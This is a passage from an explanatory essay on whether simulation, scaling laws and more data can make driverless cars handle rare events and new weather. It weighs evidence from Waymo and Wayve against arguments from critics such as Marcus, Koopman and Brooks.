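Videos contain much less information about other things a car needs to know. Two icy streets can look identical when one has twice the grip of the other, so the forces on the tyres have to come from measurements such as those on a closed course. Ordinary videos also lack lidar readings, so a model's simulated lidar in snow has to rely on recordings from cars with lidar, and those recordings are scarce.

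The model can generate a lorry coming the wrong way, but an expert, a set of rules or a reward still has to determine whether the robotaxi should brake or pull over. If the generated lorry keeps straight on when a real driver would swerve, the software may learn a manoeuvre that works only in the simulator.

Generated scenes also can't show how often something happens. Suppose engineers put a wrong-way driver in 1% of the training scenes, but the cars encounter one in only one of every million scenes on the road. A predictor based on the training rate would overestimate the chance of a wrong-way driver by a factor of 10,000, and the car might brake for headlights on a bend. Engineers can correct for this by giving those scenes less weight when they train the probabilities, but they need data from real driving to know the true rate.

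### Tests on real recordings

The evidence that generated scenes improve real driving is encouraging but thin in places. Mohamed and Huang found that simulated fog improved a detector's performance on simulated fog but not on real fog. Their simulation was fairly simple, so a modern world model might do better.

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a model that generates videos from a recorded drive. It keeps the road layout and vehicles but changes the weather and light, so the original labels still apply. Adding these videos to real training data improved lane and object detection and helped a model that plans the car's path.

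*SimScale* (2025) tested planners more directly. The researchers rebuilt recorded streets in three dimensions, moved the simulated car off its recorded path and had an automatic planner work out a sensible way to continue. Adding these scenes to real training scenes raised end-to-end planners' scores on real recordings by up to about 3 points out of 100 on an ordinary test, and by more than twice as much on a test of difficult scenes. Scores kept rising as the researchers added more simulated scenes but no new real ones.

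The larger gain on difficult scenes is good evidence that simulation can teach skills missing from the recordings. But *SimScale* varied the car's position and the traffic, so its results are not evidence about driving in snow. Neither study tested a car on a public road. Waymo relies heavily on simulation but does not appear to have published a comparison of its cars' driving with and without generated scenes.

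### Scaling laws for driving

Another approach is to train larger models on more driving of every kind and expect the rare cases to improve with the rest. Researchers study this with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used to train it. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation in training, L is the model's average error, and L₀ is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict other drivers perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The exponent α determines how quickly returns diminish. Halving the removable error takes 2^(1/α) times as much computation. For illustrative α values of 0.3 and 0.1, that is about 10 times and 1,000 times as much.

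Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, tested this at Waymo with 500,000 hours of driving. Their models predicted the movements of all the road users in a scene, including the Waymo. The error fell as a power of the computation, as it does for language models. They also found that the best model size grows about 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data, in terms of exponents. Computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by data, so the two exponents add up to 1:

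model size ∝ C^0.6, data ∝ C^0.4

With ten times the computation, a company should use a model about 4 times as large and about 2.5 times as much data. For language models, the best-known estimate is that model size and data should grow equally, each with an exponent of about 0.5.

Larger models also did better in closed-loop simulation, where their decisions moved the car. This was the most useful result for safety, and earlier sections showed that a lower average error does not guarantee it. But the closed-loop score was still an average over many scenes.

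### Whether rare events improve too

In *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2024) collected about 4 million examples of human driving, totaling more than 30,000 hours, and sorted them into 23 types of scene. Overall performance again followed a power law. Adding a small number of examples of a rare type of scene considerably improved the models' driving in such scenes. The models could also handle some new combinations of scenes and actions that had appeared only separately in training.

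This supports both adding data and choosing it carefully. A few hundred more hours of data from snow may improve driving in snow more than many thousands of ordinary hours from Phoenix. Handling new combinations of hazard and weather is a modest form of generalisation, but it is useful because nobody can record every hazard in every kind of weather.

A simple mathematical model shows how steady progress and a stubborn long tail can occur together. Marcus Hutter, in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), considered a learner that gets a kind of event right once it has met that kind, and wrong until then. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to 1/k^(1+a). After n examples, the learner has typically met the kinds with a frequency above about 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/(1+a)) most common ones. The share of events that it still gets wrong is then proportional to

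n^(−a/(1+a))

If a is 1, a hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth. The error follows a power law, but some kinds of event are always missing from the training data. Real networks do better than this because they can apply what they learned from one kind of event to a similar one. Even so, a smoothly falling error curve is not evidence that the training data covers all the rare kinds of event.

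Evidence from new cities, including the four-city experiment described earlier, gives less support to simply collecting more data. Scaling studies usually test models on driving similar to the training data, so their exponents do not predict how well a model will drive in a city or kind of weather missing from that data.

### The critics' case

Some researchers doubt that more driving and larger models will be enough. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, argues that neural networks work reliably only in situations similar to their training data, so rare situations will keep causing failures. He often cites a Tesla that its owner summoned by phone across an airfield in Spokane in 2022. The car drove into a parked private jet and kept pushing, though even a person who had never seen a jet would know not to drive into it.

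The example is weaker evidence against a system with lidar, which can detect a solid object in the way without having learned what it is. Newer camera systems also estimate which space is occupied instead of relying only on a list of known objects. Marcus's argument is harder to answer when the car has to understand what a situation means, as it did when police were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Cummings's argument about judgement concerns the same weakness.

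Philip Koopman gave Hawkins a winter example. A person who sees a third of a stop sign under snow recognises it, but a network may not if it has never trained on partly hidden signs. Developers have two good ways to deal with this. They can cover parts of the signs in their training images, which is easy, and they can store the location of every permanent stop sign in the map. Neither helps much if the software has to recognise a temporary sign that nobody thought to include. Koopman still expects a car with several kinds of sensor to manage snow eventually.

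Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, stresses how much work and human help each driverless service requires. In 2018, when several companies were promising driverless taxis much sooner, he predicted that they would not be operating in ten major American cities before 2025. Waymo reached ten cities in 2026. His correct forecast is a reason to take his scepticism seriously, but it doesn't show that he has identified the cause of the delay.

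The power cut that left Waymo cars blocking San Francisco streets in December 2025 is probably the best evidence for Brooks's view. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that these requests came in faster than staff could answer them. By Waymo's count, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could evidently handle the situation most of the time. But the system still depended on remote staff, and there were only enough of them for ordinary days.

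### The developers' case

Waymo's strongest evidence is how quickly it has launched in new places and what happened after those launches. It served the public in five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 and in 15 cities by October 2026. On a single day in February, it opened in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio, in zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). In Phoenix, by contrast, it took about three and a half years to go from its first public riders to a driverless service open to everyone.

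The safety record held up in at least one of the newer cities. In 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta through March 2026, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes than its human baseline and 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag. Both differences were statistically significant. The cars also had no crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 over the same distance, so cars that were only as safe as human drivers would have none about 30% of the time by chance.

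Critics can reply that Waymo tested in Atlanta before opening there, so its success doesn't show how the software would have done on its first day. Atlanta also has a warm climate, like the company's older cities. A fast series of launches may reflect more money and more teams working at once. In Denver, the first public rides came a year after the cars arrived. A service that launches early also may not last. KERA News' *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its Dallas service during the spring floods, three months after opening it.

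Wayve offers more direct evidence of transfer. It developed its end-to-end model mainly in Britain, then took it to the United States, where traffic drives on the other side of the road and the signs and junctions differ. Wayve reported in 2025 that about 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, were enough to bring the model close to its British performance. That is very little data for a new country, which suggests that most of what the model had learned in Britain was useful in America. But the company measured this itself, with a safety driver in the car, and a model that needs few corrections can still be far from safe enough to drive alone.

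Developers also disagree with one another. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that deploying automated cars safely at scale takes more than better AI, which is close to what Koopman and Brooks say. Wayve puts more trust in a single model that learns from varied driving. Much of the dispute is about how far learning can replace maps, separate safety checks, remote staff and months of local testing.

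### Generalisation, more data or tighter limits

A company may be able to add cities because its software generalises to unfamiliar places, because its training data now covers more places, or because it carefully limits when and where the cars drive. Each explanation would show up differently in the company's records.

| Main reason for expansion | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Generalisation | Few takeovers by specialists in the first supervised miles in a new city |
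| Wider training data | Many takeovers at first, then a sharp fall after training on local recordings |
| Limits on use | A good crash record, but many streets, hours or kinds of weather excluded |

Waymo does not publish takeovers by city, so outsiders have to judge from indirect evidence. Generalisation probably explains much of its success in warm cities. No company could record every junction and driver in Atlanta, and Waymo's cars could hardly have driven 5.4 million miles there with so few injuries if they had only memorised familiar scenes. Wider data must have helped too. Wayve's result fits both explanations, since its model transferred well but still needed several hundred hours of local driving.

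After the flood recall, Waymo kept its cars away from roads likely to flood, and it suspended its Bay Area service before the late-November storm. Those decisions were sensible, but they extended the service to more places without extending it to more kinds of weather. Similarly, Waymo added Denver, a snowy city, to its service area in September, when there was no snow.

Regulators can make such limits explicit. In the European Union, according to TNW, a system's weather limits are part of its official approval, and the car has to bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches them. Waymo was due to begin mapping Munich in autumn 2026 for a service planned for late 2027, so it would have to specify which winter conditions its cars can handle there. American riders and researchers have no equivalent document for Denver. The most informative figure there would be the share of snowy hours in which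 Waymo's cars kept running while human taxi drivers were still working. A high share and a low crash rate would show that the software can handle snow, but nobody could judge that from a perfect crash record if the cars stayed in the depot whenever it snowed.
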